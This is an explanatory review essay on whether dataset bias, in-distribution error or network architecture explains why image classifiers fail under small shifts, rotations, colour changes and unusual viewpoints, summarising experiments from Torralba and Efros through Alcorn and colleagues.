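# Does dataset bias explain why image classifiers fail when viewpoint or lighting changes?

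## The two explanations and what each predicts

An image classifier is a program that takes a picture and returns one label from a fixed list, such as "car" or "mug". Many classifiers do well on test photographs from the same source as their training pictures but fail on pictures from another source. For example, in *Unbiased Look at Dataset Bias*, Torralba and Efros (2011) trained a car classifier on MSRC, a collection that researchers had gathered themselves, and tested it on MSRC and five other collections. In the examples they printed, it picked out cars only in MSRC. Its average precision (a score that reaches 100 when every picture with a car ranks above every picture without one) was 68.4 on MSRC and averaged 26.8 on the other five. Random ranking would have scored about 5, so the classifier still did better than chance on the other collections.

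Image classifiers often change their answer when an object turns slightly, moves across the frame or is lit differently. The dataset bias explanation is that training pictures show objects from a narrow range of angles and in a narrow range of lighting, so the altered picture resembles none of them. Azulay and Weiss attributed failures under small shifts partly to photographers' habits. Other researchers argue that many of these errors occur on pictures like those in the training set. Madan, Pfister and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarial examples within the training distribution*, trained networks on rendered objects with evenly sampled camera and light settings and still found errors within the range of those settings.

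### Classifiers and distributions

Nearly all current classifiers are neural networks, which process an image through many steps of arithmetic using a large number of adjustable values called weights. Training repeatedly runs labelled images through the network, measures the error in the output and adjusts the weights to reduce it. A convolutional network slides small filters across the image, each responding to a local pattern such as an edge, and passes the resulting maps through further layers of filters while shrinking them. A vision transformer cuts the image into square patches, turns each patch into a list of numbers and combines information from all the patches at every layer. Both produce a score for each category, and the category with the highest score becomes the label.

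The *training distribution* is the probability distribution that produces the training images and their labels. Nobody can write it down for web photographs, since it depends on what people photograph, how they hold the camera, what they upload and what the collector's search returned. The experimenter can write it down for rendered images, because a program picks every camera position and light from a stated range. The *test distribution* produces the images used to test the classifier. Benchmark builders usually split one collection at random into training and test images, which makes the two distributions the same. An *in-distribution error* is a mistake on an image that the training distribution could have produced. An *out-of-distribution input* is an image that the training distribution would never or almost never produce. *Nuisance variables* are properties that should not affect the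 label, such as camera position or light colour.

Mathematicians use the terms support and density to distinguish "never" from "almost never." The *support* of a distribution is the set of inputs with non-zero probability density, and the *density* describes how often inputs of each kind turn up. Suppose that one mug photograph in 100,000 shows the mug from directly above. The overhead view is then in the support, but a training set of 1,000 mug photographs has a 99% chance of containing no overhead view. If it contains none, the trained weights are the same as if the view were outside the support.

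Cai, Namkoong and Yadlowsky (2023), in *Diagnosing Model Performance Under Distribution Shift*, built this point into a method for comparing a training distribution with a target one. Writing $p(x)$ for the density of an input in training and $q(x)$ for its density in use, they make the comparison on a shared distribution with density

$$s(x) \propto \frac{p(x)\,q(x)}{p(x)+q(x)}.$$

Where $p(x)$ is far smaller than $q(x)$, the fraction is close to $p(x)$. So a view that is common in use but very rare in training has almost no weight in the shared part, even though it lies in both supports. Sampling camera and light settings uniformly avoids most such cases, because no viewing direction is rarer than another and the range ends abruptly.

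### What dataset bias means

Torralba and Efros asked how well a dataset represents the visual world, but gave no formula for dataset bias. They conceded that nobody can measure representativeness directly, because the comparison would need a second dataset with its own biases. For questions about viewpoint and lighting, dataset bias can usefully be defined as a systematic difference between the training images and the images a classifier is used on, or an association in the training set between a category and irrelevant conditions. Social bias, such as gender or racial stereotypes, is a separate matter, as Liu and He (2024) point out in *A Decade's Battle on Dataset Bias*. A dataset of indoor furniture is mostly free of social bias but still represents the visual world very badly.

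Torralba and Efros listed several sources of bias, including selection of particular kinds of scene, inconsistent labels, a poor sample of what a category is *not*, and capture bias, which is photographers' tendency to take pictures of objects in similar ways. Capture bias matters most for viewpoint and lighting. According to *A Deeper Look at Dataset Bias* (2015), it covers the device and the collector's preferences for point of view and lighting.

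A training set can fall short in three ways, and Torralba and Efros supply an example of each:

- A view is absent. If a dataset defines "car" as the rear view of a racing car, no reasonable algorithm will label the side view of a family sedan a car.
- A view is rare. A Google image search for "mug" returned almost only mugs with the handle on the right.
- A view or setting is tied to one category. Where every boat sits on water, a classifier can score well by detecting the water.

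The remedies differ. The sedan requires new photographs, whereas flipping the existing training images left to right fixes the problem with the mugs. For the boat classifier, Torralba and Efros recommend adding many pictures of rivers, lakes and sea without boats; more pictures of boats on water would not help.

Besides these illustrations, the same paper has measurements. The best-known comes from a game called "Name That Dataset", in which a classifier had to identify which of twelve collections a picture came from. It was right 39% of the time, against 8% for guessing. When Torralba and Efros repeated the game using only cropped-out cars from five collections, the score was 61%, against 20% for guessing. Some of the differences were visible by eye. Caltech-101 was strongly skewed toward side views, while the PASCAL collection had cars at unusual angles. In the cross-collection test that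 produced the MSRC result, the average precision for cars, averaged over six collections, fell from 53.4 on the collection a classifier was trained on to 27.5 on the others.

That last drop is weaker evidence about viewpoint than it looks, because the 2011 classifiers used hand-designed image features rather than deep networks, and because the collections differ in difficulty. A "person" classifier trained on ImageNet, a large set of web images, scored 20.7 on ImageNet itself and 33.9 on the other collections, because two of them were easy. Torralba and Efros noted that the comparison can also understate capture bias. This bias may be similar across collections, and comparing photographs does not reveal a habit that all photographers share.

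Modern networks are much better at the naming game. Liu and He reached 84.7% on three huge web collections, where guessing gives 33.3%. But Saleknia and Sabokrou (2026), in *What Are We Really Measuring?*, showed that much of this success comes from image resolution. They shrank each picture, enlarged it again and kept only the difference from the original. Networks trained on these differences scored 88 to 89%, higher than networks trained on the pictures themselves. When they grouped the pictures by content, using features from DINOv2, a general-purpose vision network, the groups matched the collections only 46.95% of the time. The collections could still differ in capture bias. DINOv2 is trained to give the same output for differently cropped and recoloured versions of a picture, so its features would tend to hide differences in framing and light. Neither result is good evidence of how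 many viewpoints a web collection covers.

### Splitting the error into two terms

Let $P$ be the training distribution, $Q$ the distribution under changed conditions, and $\mathrm{err}_P$ and $\mathrm{err}_Q$ the share of images that the classifier gets wrong under each. Then

$$\mathrm{err}_Q = \underbrace{\mathrm{err}_P}_{\text{in-distribution error}} + \underbrace{(\mathrm{err}_Q - \mathrm{err}_P)}_{\text{shift gap}}.$$

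This is true by arithmetic, whatever causes the errors. Someone who blames dataset bias is claiming that the shift gap makes up most of the sum. Madan and colleagues found substantial in-distribution error for camera and light changes, even when the shift gap was zero by construction. Both terms can be large at once, so a finding about one refutes a claim about the other only if the claim was that the other term explains all of the error.

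In an example from outside vision, Cai and colleagues trained a model on data from West Virginia to predict whether a person has a job. It was right for 70% of people there and 61% in Maryland. The change in population explains the 9-point shift gap, but not the other 30 points of error in Maryland, which the model already had in West Virginia.

The shift gap has parts of its own. With $R_P(x)$ for the expected error on input $x$ when labels follow the training distribution, $R_Q(x)$ for the same quantity in use, and $S$ for the shared distribution described above, Cai and colleagues write the gap as

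$$\big(\mathbb{E}_S[R_P]-\mathbb{E}_P[R_P]\big)+\mathbb{E}_S[R_Q-R_P]+\big(\mathbb{E}_Q[R_Q]-\mathbb{E}_S[R_Q]\big).$$

From left to right, the brackets measure the drop in performance from more inputs that are hard but familiar, from a changed relation between input and label, and from inputs that the training data rarely or never contained. Statisticians often use a coarser split into covariate shift (the inputs change) and outcome shift (the labels for given inputs change). *Who experiences large model decay and why?* (2025) starts from this split.

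For viewpoint and light, the changed-relation term should be close to zero, since a mug remains a mug from any side. The term is no longer close to zero if the image is described only by its background and, for example, water goes with boats in training but not in use. The hard-but-familiar term makes it difficult to divide the blame cleanly. Suppose that a classifier often errs on cars seen head-on, although its training set contained plenty of them, and that head-on cars are twice as common in use as in training. The error rate rises, and the rise counts as shift gap, even though the classifier already had this weakness on the training distribution.

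If researchers have tuned their models against the same test images for years, the measured $\mathrm{err}_P$ is too low, and part of the apparent shift gap comes from overuse of the test set. *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (2019) examined this by evaluating many models on newly collected test images. Overuse would have hurt the latest models most, because they had gone through the most tuning, but their advantage over older models grew on the new images. This suggests that the drop in accuracy on the new images came mainly from a difference between the two sets of images.

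### Four tests

The two explanations come apart on four things that experimenters can check.

| Test | Dataset bias as main cause | In-distribution error as main cause |
|---|---|---|
| Where errors fall | On views that are rare or absent in training | On all views, common ones included |
| Matching training and test distributions | Most errors disappear | Most errors remain |
| Adding the missing views | Accuracy on them becomes good | Accuracy on them rises only to a level that is still poor |
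| Distance from errors to correct answers | Errors lie far off, among unfamiliar views | Errors lie close to correctly classified images, inside the distribution |

The location of errors is most informative for networks trained on web photographs, where some views are rarer than others. If the training set samples views evenly, dataset bias gives little reason to expect errors, and no reason to expect them at particular views.

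Matching the training and test distributions is the most direct test, but some pictures are hard for anybody to recognize. A bottle seen from directly below, for example, looks like a circle. If a classifier still gets it wrong after training on thousands of such pictures, dataset bias is not the cause, and better training might not help either. Another test is to add new views to the training set, but this usually increases the number of images, which helps under either explanation. Unless the experimenter holds the total fixed, it is hard to attribute any gain to the new angles.

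The closeness of errors to correctly classified images needs the most careful interpretation. Any classifier that is right for some camera positions and wrong for others has a boundary where nearly identical positions give a correct answer and an error. Finding such a pair is therefore not evidence for either explanation. The relevant measure is the distance from a typical correctly classified image to its nearest error.

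Network architecture or too few samples could also cause in-distribution errors, even without dataset bias. For example, layers that shrink an image map by keeping every second value can make the output depend on exactly where an object sits. With ten or more camera and light settings, most combinations remain untried even when the space is sampled evenly.

The closeness test also measures worst-case performance near a given image, rather than average-case accuracy, which is the share of randomly drawn test images that a network classifies correctly. *In-Distribution Adversarial Attacks on Object Recognition Models Using Gradient-Free Search* (Madan, Sasaki and colleagues, 2025) introduces a method called CMA-Search, which starts from a correctly classified image and tries nearby camera or light settings until it finds an error. Such an error is an *in-distribution adversarial example*, and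 the *attack rate* is the share of starting images for which the search finds one.

A toy case shows how much the two measures can differ. A camera moves around an object in 1,000 steps, and a classifier is wrong at 10 of them, so its accuracy is 99%. If the 10 errors are spread evenly around the circle, every correct position is within 50 steps of an error, so a search that reaches 50 steps in either direction has an attack rate of 100%. If the 10 errors are side by side, the same search succeeds from only about 10% of the correct positions. An attack rate of 70% therefore does not mean that the network gets 70% of pictures wrong, and it cannot replace $\mathrm{err}_P$ in the sum above, where both terms are averages over random draws.

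## Small shifts, rotations, crops and colour changes in networks trained on web photographs

Small shifts in a photograph can change an image classifier's answer, even though most classifiers are trained in a way that should make such shifts harmless. Before each photograph enters the network, the training program cuts out a crop of random size and position, so over many rounds the network trains on the same dog a little further left, a little lower or a little larger. This is a form of *data augmentation*, the practice of training on altered copies of the images. Convolution should also help, because a filter that slides across the whole picture responds to an ear in the same way wherever the ear is. *Why do deep convolutional networks generalize so poorly to small image transformations?* (Azulay and Weiss, 2018) attributes the changed answers to photographers' habits and to the way networks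 shrink their internal maps.

Their argument about photographers is the fullest statement of the dataset bias explanation for small shifts. Training only pushes a network to label the training images and their augmented copies correctly. It can do this by ignoring shifts in pictures of that kind, while its labels for other pictures still change erratically when the content moves. If photographers place and size their subjects in habitual ways, the network ignores shifts only in a narrow group of pictures, which excludes, for example, a picture of a terrier far off across a field.

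A system is *shift invariant* if its output stays the same when the image content moves sideways or up and down. Azulay and Weiss call a system fully invariant if this holds for any picture, and partially invariant if it holds only for pictures that resemble its training images. They argue that augmentation produces only partial invariance.

To measure the habit, they marked the dogs' eyes by hand in ImageNet's Tibetan terrier pictures and plotted the eyes' positions and spacing. Almost all the pictures were centred close-ups of the face. They also ran a chi-squared test (a standard check of whether counts depart from an expected pattern by more than chance) across all ImageNet categories, and concluded that the collection is extremely biased in the sizes and locations of its objects. Such a test detects even slight skews in a large collection, so the terrier plot better shows how strong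 the habit can be. Neither measurement connects the habit to the networks' mistakes.

### One-pixel tests

For that connection Azulay and Weiss turned to *pretrained networks*, which experimenters test as released, without having chosen the training images. They took six, three each from the software libraries Keras and PyTorch, and ran them on 1,000 random ImageNet images. They altered each image by a single pixel under four protocols:

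- Crop: cut a random square out of the photograph, following the same recipe as in training, and resize it to the 224 × 224 pixels that most of the networks expect. Then move the square diagonally by one pixel and cut again.
- Black: shrink the photograph until its shorter side is 100 pixels, place it at random on a black 224 × 224 square, then move it by one pixel.
- Filled: do the same, but fill the surroundings with a blend of nearby colours from the photograph.
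- Resize: keep the shrunken photograph where it is on the black square and change its size by one pixel.

People cannot see the difference between the two images in a pair. Nor did the experimenters search for a harmful shift; they applied one and recorded whether the network's top answer changed. Under some protocols it changed in nearly 30% of cases. The rates for two of the protocols were:

| Protocol and library | VGG16 | ResNet50 | DenseNet121 |
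|---|---|---|---|
| Crop, PyTorch | 6.2% | 6.1% | 6.8% |
| Crop, Keras | 5% | 14% | not tested |
| Black, PyTorch | 18% | 20% | 19% |
| Black, Keras | 11% | 29% | not tested |

The crop protocol is about as close to the training distribution as a test on web photographs can be, because the photographs come from the same collection as the training images and the program crops them in the same way. The PyTorch networks still changed their answers on 6 to 7% of images. If each picture has only one right label, at least one of the two answers in each of these cases is an in-distribution error. Dataset bias could still explain some of these errors, since a picture can belong to the training distribution but be rare in it. The rate of changed answers is also small compared with the networks' ordinary error rates, as ResNet50 mislabels about 24% of unshifted ImageNet test images.

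Under the black protocol the PyTorch rates were about three times as high. Besides shifting the object, this protocol shrinks the photograph to less than half the usual width, which makes one pixel a bigger step relative to the object, and adds a black border. Azulay and Weiss varied the size of the embedded photograph and found that, for the more modern networks, a one-pixel change altered the answer about 10% of the time at sizes near 220 pixels and about 30% near 100. They interpret this as a loss of invariance on images unlike the training images. That is plausible, but a smaller photograph also has a wider border, so the experiment does not separate the effect of size from that of the border.

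Under the crop protocol, predictions changed more than twice as often for the Keras ResNet50 as for the PyTorch one. Both networks have the same design and were trained on ImageNet, so photographers' habits cannot explain the difference. Something in the training recipe or the software must also matter a good deal.

In a further test with the protocol held fixed, Azulay and Weiss measured the typicality of 1,000 centre-cropped images. They defined typicality as how closely an image resembled its ten nearest neighbours in the training set, using the features in ResNet50's next-to-last layer. Under the crop protocol, a one-pixel shift almost never changed the label of the most typical images, but it changed the label of the least typical close to 30% of the time. Three networks gave similar curves.

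This is the study's best evidence for the dataset bias explanation, but untypical images also tend to be difficult. The examples show distant dogs among several other objects. When a network's two highest scores are nearly tied, a tiny change can swap them, whatever caused the near tie. Azulay and Weiss found that one network's confidence in its answer also predicted how unstable other networks would be on the same image, though apparently less well than typicality did. Difficulty and rarity therefore probably each account for part of the curve. Another weakness is that the typicality score comes from the features of a network much like those being tested.

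### Downsampling and the sampling theorem

The other cause is the networks' arithmetic. When a picture shifts by one pixel, the map that a convolutional filter produces shifts by one pixel too. Many networks end with *global average pooling*, which replaces each map with its average over all positions. This average does not depend on where the high values are, so a network of convolutions followed by global average pooling would be fully shift-invariant, ignoring edge effects. But to save computation, practical networks also *downsample*, which means keeping only every second value of a map, and they usually do this several times.

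*Making Convolutional Networks Shift-Invariant Again* (Zhang, 2019) gives the example of a row of pixels with the values 0, 0, 1, 1, 0, 0, 1, 1. Max-pooling, a common way of shrinking a map, takes the larger value from each successive pair, which leaves 0, 1, 0, 1. If the row is shifted by one pixel, the pairs fall differently and the result is 1, 1, 1, 1, which has twice the average although the pattern is the same.

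Signal engineers call this *aliasing*, the distortion that comes from sampling a signal too coarsely to capture its detail. It also makes wheels in films appear to turn backwards. By the Shannon-Nyquist sampling theorem, the sampling frequency must be at least twice the highest frequency in the signal to avoid aliasing.

Azulay and Weiss applied the theorem to networks through a property called *shiftability*, which they took from earlier work on image filters. Write $r(x)$ for the response of a feature detector at position $x$, and $x_i$ for the positions that remain after downsampling. The response is shiftable if the remaining values are enough to reconstruct all the others by a fixed interpolation rule $B$:

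$$r(x)=\sum_i B(x-x_i)\,r(x_i).$$

By the sampling theorem, this holds exactly when the remaining positions are dense enough for the detail in $r$. Adding up both sides over every position gives

$$\sum_x r(x)=\sum_i r(x_i)\sum_x B(x-x_i)=K\sum_i r(x_i).$$

Here $K$ is the total of $B$ over all positions, which is the same for every $x_i$. Shifting the image moves the responses without changing their total, so the left side stays the same. The sum over the remaining positions must then stay the same too. Global pooling computes this sum, up to a constant, so pooling a shiftable response is shift-invariant even after downsampling.

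Without shiftability, invariance is guaranteed only for shifts by a whole multiple of the network's total downsampling factor. That factor is 60 in InceptionResNetV2, one of the Keras networks, so exact invariance holds for one in 3,600 possible shifts. Azulay and Weiss trained classifiers on the output of intermediate layers to see where invariance disappears. A one-pixel shift changed the answer less than 5% of the time with early layers, and more often with deeper ones.

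This explanation does not involve the training images, but the two causes can work together. A network could learn smooth filters whose feature maps survive downsampling. Augmentation encourages this, but only for images like those in the training set.

### Networks designed for shift invariance

The standard remedy for aliasing is to blur before downsampling. Zhang split max-pooling into two steps, taking the maximum at every position and then discarding half the values, and put a blur between them. In the example above, the two shifted versions now give 0.5, 1, 0.5, 1 and 0.75, 0.75, 0.75, 0.75, which have the same average. Consistency is the share of images that get the same label at two different positions. On ImageNet, blurring raised ResNet50's consistency by 0.8 to 2.1 percentage points, depending on the filter, and its accuracy by 0.7 to 0.9 points. Consistency rose more, from 88.1%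 to as much as 98.1%, in a network trained without shifted copies on CIFAR-10, which has ten categories of 32 × 32 pixel images.

Azulay and Weiss ran Zhang's blurred networks through their own protocols and found that the blurring had a fairly small effect. One-pixel shifts still changed the answer about 15% of the time when the photograph was much smaller than usual on its black square, and up to 20% of the time for atypical images. They attributed this to the nonlinear steps between layers, which set all values below a threshold to zero. Suppose blurring and downsampling turn one picture into 0, 4, 4, 0 and its shifted copy into 1, 6, 1, 0. Both rows add up to 8, but a threshold of 5 sets the whole first row to zero and leaves a nonzero value in the second.

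*Truly shift-invariant convolutional neural networks* (Chaman and Dokmanić, 2020) proposes a different remedy. Keeping every second value in both directions selects one of four possible grids of positions. Ordinary networks always keep the same grid, and a one-pixel shift moves the picture's values onto another one. *Adaptive polyphase sampling* instead computes the sum of squares on each grid and keeps the grid with the largest sum. A shift changes which grid that is but not the values on it, so the later layers receive the same map, at most displaced. Thresholds don't undo this match, because they act on identical values.

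With this change, a ResNet-18 on ImageNet went from 80.4% to 100% consistency, and its accuracy rose by about 2 points. On CIFAR-10, networks with the change were perfectly consistent even before training. The result holds for *circular* shifts, in which pixels that leave one side of the image return on the other. With random crops and ordinary edge padding, ResNet-18's consistency on CIFAR-10 rose only from 90.8% to 95.1%.

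Chaman and Dokmanić also turned the CIFAR-10 test pictures upside down, which certainly made them unlike the training images. Consistency under shifts fell from 97.8% to 84.9% in a network trained to ignore shifts through augmentation, as Azulay and Weiss would expect, and from 98.2% to 89.2% in a network that used blurring. It stayed at 100% in the networks with adaptive sampling. But accuracy fell in all four networks, from about 94% to between 45% and 48%. Changing the architecture removed the instability under shifts but barely reduced the errors on unfamiliar orientations.

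A network can classify shifted images consistently and still be wrong. *Learnable Polyphase Sampling for Shift Invariant and Equivariant Convolutional Networks* (2022), which replaces the sum-of-squares rule with one that the network learns, gives the extreme example of a network that outputs zero for every picture and is therefore perfectly shift-invariant. The shiftability proof also covers only movement within the image plane, so it gives no guarantee when a camera moves around an object and brings new surfaces into view.

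### Rotations and larger shifts

Engstrom, Tran and colleagues (2017), in *Exploring the Landscape of Spatial Robustness*, tested rotations of up to 30° either way combined with shifts of up to about 10% of the image size. They measured accuracy under one random combination per image and under a grid of 775 combinations, where an image counted as correct only if the network was right on all of them. A ResNet-50 was right on 76.0% of unaltered ImageNet images, 63.4% of randomly altered ones and 31.4% under the grid. Accuracy still fell from 73.6% to 15.4% under the grid when they trained and tested on images with a black margin wide enough to prevent any cropping, so losing the corners of the images does not explain the drop.

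They then trained networks on images with random rotations and shifts from the same ranges, which put the tested alterations inside the training distribution. On ImageNet, accuracy under a random alteration rose to 68.6%, slightly higher than the new network's 66.0% on unaltered images. The gap between altered and unaltered images disappeared, as the dataset bias explanation predicts, though partly because the network became 10 points worse on unaltered images. Worst-case accuracy under the grid rose only from 31.4% to 32.9%.

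Hosseini and Poovendran (2018), in *Semantic Adversarial Examples*, shifted the hue of every pixel in a CIFAR-10 picture by the same amount, kept brightness fixed, and changed saturation as little as possible. They tried up to 1,000 random settings per picture, stopping when the network gave a wrong answer. This search reduced a VGG16 network's accuracy from 93.6% to 5.7%. The first random hue change caused an error on more than 14% of pictures. A network also trained on recoloured pictures had an accuracy of 89.9% on normal pictures and 69.1% after the search.

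Both studies searched for the worst alteration, so their results translate into attack rates. The rates below follow from the published accuracies.

| Images and alterations | Ordinary training | Training that includes the alterations |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST (handwritten digits), rotation and shift | 74% | 4% |
| CIFAR-10, rotation and shift | 97% | 35% |
| CIFAR-10, colour | 94% | 23% |
| ImageNet, rotation and shift | 59% | 50% |

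For digits and small pictures, training on altered images removes most of the vulnerability, so a lack of such images probably caused most of it. On ImageNet, the same training removes very little. One possible reason is that ImageNet has 1,000 categories, some as similar as two breeds of terrier, so a small alteration is more likely to change the classifier's answer. These experiments did not test this explanation.

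Another result from Engstrom and colleagues is evidence against missing images as the main cause on ImageNet. For each training image, they drew ten random alterations from the same ranges as before and trained only on the one that the network handled worst. Accuracy under the grid rose from 32.9% to 52.8%, and accuracy on unaltered images returned to 76.1%. This method used difficult alterations more often, which took about six times as much computation.

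In the ImageNet examples that Engstrom and colleagues plotted, the angles that caused errors were scattered, with correct answers in between. If unfamiliarity were the only cause, one would expect a network to be right up to some angle and wrong beyond it. Engstrom and colleagues did not blame dataset bias, and suggested that both architectures and training procedures need new techniques.

Hosseini and Poovendran did not blame dataset bias either. They argued from *shape bias*, people's tendency to name objects by shape more than by colour, that a classifier should recognize an object in any colour. Training on recoloured pictures cut the attack's success rate from 94% to 23%, which fits the dataset bias explanation fairly well. But they warned that a network trained this way may be just as vulnerable to some other change that preserves the object.

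### Crops that differ by a pixel or two

In the black and filled protocols, the whole photograph moves, while a slightly different crop also removes a strip of pixels at one edge. In *Minimal Images in Deep Neural Networks*, Srivastava, Ben-Yosef and Boix (2019) ran three networks on every possible square crop of a given size from 500 ImageNet images. They called a crop *fragile* if moving it by one pixel, or shrinking it by two, switched the network between a correct and an incorrect answer. They counted an answer as correct if the right label was among the network's top five.

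For ResNet, the worst of the three, almost 2% of crops were fragile to at least one way of shrinking when the crop's side was 80% of the image's shorter side. At 20%, almost 8% were. Small crops often show only part of an object, or none of it, so the results for large crops are more informative.

The experimenters then asked whether fragile crops are just another case of missing shift invariance. On CIFAR-10, they widened the network's pooling regions to cover the whole image, which should make it insensitive to position. For a 12-pixel picture moved around a black background, this cut the share of one-pixel shifts that changed the answer from 75% to 10%. The share of 12-pixel crops that were fragile fell by only about 10 points, to roughly 65%. Even a network that is insensitive to an object's position can change its answer when a few pixels enter or leave at the border.

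Training on small crops reduced the share of fragile crops at that size by more than 12 percentage points, but many remained. Srivastava and colleagues treat fragility as a failure in its own right, not as a result of dataset bias. They mention bias only when discussing fragile crops of pure background, which a network can label because certain backgrounds go with certain categories.

People were less sensitive than networks to small changes in cropping. The experimenters drew 40 fragile crops at random and paired each with the slightly smaller version that a network got wrong. Separate groups of 20 online workers named the object in each version, and their success rates differed by 14.5 points on average. The networks' confidence in the right label differed by 56 points. The comparison favours people, because the experimenters had picked the pairs for their effect on networks. Earlier work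 that they cite also found the reverse, with human recognition dropping sharply at tiny crops where the networks' accuracy declined only gradually.

### Newer networks and larger collections

The networks in these studies date from 2014 to 2017, and most were trained on about 1.2 million images. If narrow training data were the main problem, training on billions of photographs might fix it. In *Lost in Translation*, Shifman and Weiss (2024) tested this on DINOv2 and on OpenCLIP, which was trained on 2 billion image-caption pairs. They used 1,000 ImageNet images in which the object stays fully visible in every crop, and moved the crop by one pixel, so that one row or column of pixels left the picture and a new one entered. This imitates a very slight turn of the camera. The table gives the share of images for which the output changed.

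| Network | Label changed, random one-pixel shift | Label changed, worst one-pixel shift | Nearest neighbour changed, worst one-pixel shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet50 (ImageNet only) | 5.5% | 13.6% | 53.7% |
| ConvNeXt-L (ImageNet only) | 2.1% | 5.7% | 34.4% |
| OpenCLIP | 5.6% | 14.6% | 43.0% |
| DINOv2 | 2.4% | 6.6% | 37.6% |
| AFC (designed for shift invariance) | 1.0% | 2.7% | 10.2% |

The study's headline figure, that a one-pixel shift can significantly change the representation of about 40% of images, comes from the last column. For this measure, the experimenters used each network's internal representation of an image to find the most similar of 1,300 pictures in the same category, then checked whether the shift led to a different picture. Two pictures may be almost equally similar to the image, so a tiny change can swap them. Such a swap matters to anyone who builds on these representations,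 but it is not a classification error, and the labels changed much less often.

More training data did not by itself make labels more stable. OpenCLIP's labels changed about as often as those of the older ResNet50, though the comparison is rough because OpenCLIP's labels came from a nearest-neighbour vote rather than a trained classifier. ConvNeXt-L, trained on ImageNet alone, did slightly better than DINOv2. These results are evidence that larger datasets will not solve the problem. They are weaker evidence against dataset bias as the explanation, because even billions of web photographs can be framed in similar ways.

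AFC is a convolutional network that replaces the usual thresholds with polynomial functions, which do not bring aliasing back after a blur. Its output does not change under circular shifts, but in this test the pixels at the border were new, and it still changed its label for 2.7% of images at the worst shift. *Alias-Free ViT* (2025) applied the same approach to a vision transformer. Under circular shifts of whole pixels, the ordinary version gave the same label 91.4% of the time. Its accuracy was 82.0% without shifts, but it got only 70.9% of images right at every shift. The redesigned version gave the same label 99.5% of the time and got 81.3% of images right at every shift. It did equally well under half-pixel shifts, where adaptive polyphase sampling gave the same label only 94.0% of the time.

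Shifman and Weiss also offered a remedy that needs no retraining. Their program gives every smaller crop of a picture a score by a fixed rule, and passes only the highest-scoring crop to the network. After a small shift, nearly all the same crops are still available, so the program usually picks the same one. If the winner is equally likely to be anywhere in an $n \times n$ picture, crops are $k$ pixels wide and the shift is at most $\Delta$ pixels, the chance that no shift changes the choice is at least

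$$\left(\frac{n-k+1-2\Delta}{n-k+1+2\Delta}\right)^2.$$

For 150-pixel crops of a 256-pixel picture and one-pixel shifts, this comes to 93%. The rule can be arbitrary, such as comparing the crop with a fixed pattern of random noise. With such a rule, the share of images for which DINOv2 changed its label at the worst one-pixel shift fell from 6.6% to 1.3%, and its accuracy fell from 84.1% to 82.7%. This did not require changing the network's weights or using photographs with unusual framing.

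*Test-Time Canonicalization by Foundation Models for Robust Perception* (2025) starts more directly from the dataset bias explanation. Its method generates several versions of a picture, for example at different rotations, and uses large pretrained models to select the most typical one, because the classifier's training probably covered it. The method has to select a typical version because consistently choosing an unfamiliar one would give consistent but wrong answers.

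Stability under shifts does not carry over to other image changes. In *Parameter-Efficient Architectural Modifications for Translation-Invariant CNNs* (2026), modifying a convolutional network made it more stable only under shifts. Every version steadily lost accuracy as the images were rotated from 0° to 20°, and the unmodified network was among the most robust to rotation.

### What web photographs cannot settle

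None of these experiments can establish whether a particular test image lies inside the distribution behind web photographs, because nobody can write that distribution down. A terrier tilted by 15° and lit from the left may appear in ImageNet a dozen times or never. Nobody can count such images, because web photographs do not come with records of camera angle, distance and lighting. Typicality scores are a substitute, but they measure how closely pictures resemble each other in a network's representation. A picture can therefore score low because it is rare or because its features are hard to extract.

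Training on altered copies only partly helps. Engstrom and colleagues knew which rotations their augmented networks had trained on, but not which poses, backgrounds and lighting the photographs contained before rotation. An error on a photograph rotated by 12° may come from the rotation or from a rare pose in the original. The alterations can also produce pictures that cameras seldom take. Rotating a photograph of a dog tilts the horizon too, and shifting its hue can turn the grass purple. When a network fails on such a picture, the unusual background may contribute as much as the change to the object.

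## Unusual viewpoints and lighting shown to pretrained networks

An experimenter can fully control the test image by rendering a 3D model of an object with a chosen camera position and lighting, then show the image to a pretrained network. The network's training distribution is still unknown, so an error on an unusual viewpoint may come from a view missing in training, an image that anyone would find hard to recognize, or a flaw in the rendering.

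### Familiar objects in random poses

For *Strike (with) a Pose* (2019), Alcorn, Li and colleagues bought about a hundred 3D object models and kept the 30 of highest quality. All 30 belonged to ImageNet categories. Twenty were vehicles, such as a school bus and a jeep, and the rest were other things seen in traffic scenes. They tested Google's Inception-v3, which labels 77% of ImageNet photographs correctly. On 36 ordinary views of each object, upright and turned in steps of 30°, it labeled 83% correctly.

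*Strike (with) a Pose* (2019) sampled a million random poses per object at each of three light levels. Each pose combined three rotation angles, taken from the full circle, with a random position and distance within the camera's field of view. For the median object, the network labelled only 3.09% of the pictures correctly. The figure ranged from 0.3% for the jeep to 50% for the umbrella, according to the paper's supplement.

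The ordinary and random views differed in distance as well as rotation. The ordinary views came from three fixed distances, whereas the random ones varied widely, and correct classifications were concentrated among objects close to the camera. To separate the factors, Alcorn and colleagues took 100 correctly classified poses per object and changed one setting at a time to 100 random values. The table gives medians across objects.

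| Setting changed | Share of changes that caused an error | Distance to the nearest error |
|---|---|---|
| Sideways position | 42% | 2 pixels |
| Vertical position | 49% | 4.5 pixels |
| Distance from the camera | 81% | 5.4% change in size |
| Yaw (turning left or right) | 69% | 10.3° |
| Pitch (tipping forwards or backwards) | 83% | 8.0° |
| Roll (tipping sideways) | 81% | 9.2° |

Distance alone caused errors about as often as tipping the object over. Real objects caused the same problem in *Are we done with object recognition?* (2017), where an operator moved them back and forth in front of a robot, and a network trained on ImageNet failed mostly when they were far away. The paper attributes this to scale bias in datasets like ImageNet, where objects are usually large in the picture. But distant objects also cover fewer pixels, so accuracy would probably drop somewhat even without this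 bias.

The distances to the nearest error, though small, are larger than they would be if errors fell at random. With 83 errors among 100 random pitch angles, the nearest would be only about 2° away on average, whereas Alcorn and colleagues found 8°. Correct answers therefore occur in small ranges of neighboring poses. These poses clustered around particular rotation angles, while confident errors were spread about evenly across all angles. This is roughly the pattern we would expect if the network had learned a few common views and little in between.

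Alcorn and colleagues hypothesized that ImageNet may omit uncommon poses, or that networks may fail when poses they know are slightly disturbed. To check the first hypothesis, they randomly selected failing poses and searched the roughly 1,300 training photographs in the same category for the five most similar to each. They saw no similar poses in the results. They measured similarity with AlexNet, an older ImageNet network that mislabelled 99.67% of random poses. AlexNet might not match an upside-down bus to a photograph of one even if the training set contained it, so the search is only weak evidence that the poses are missing.

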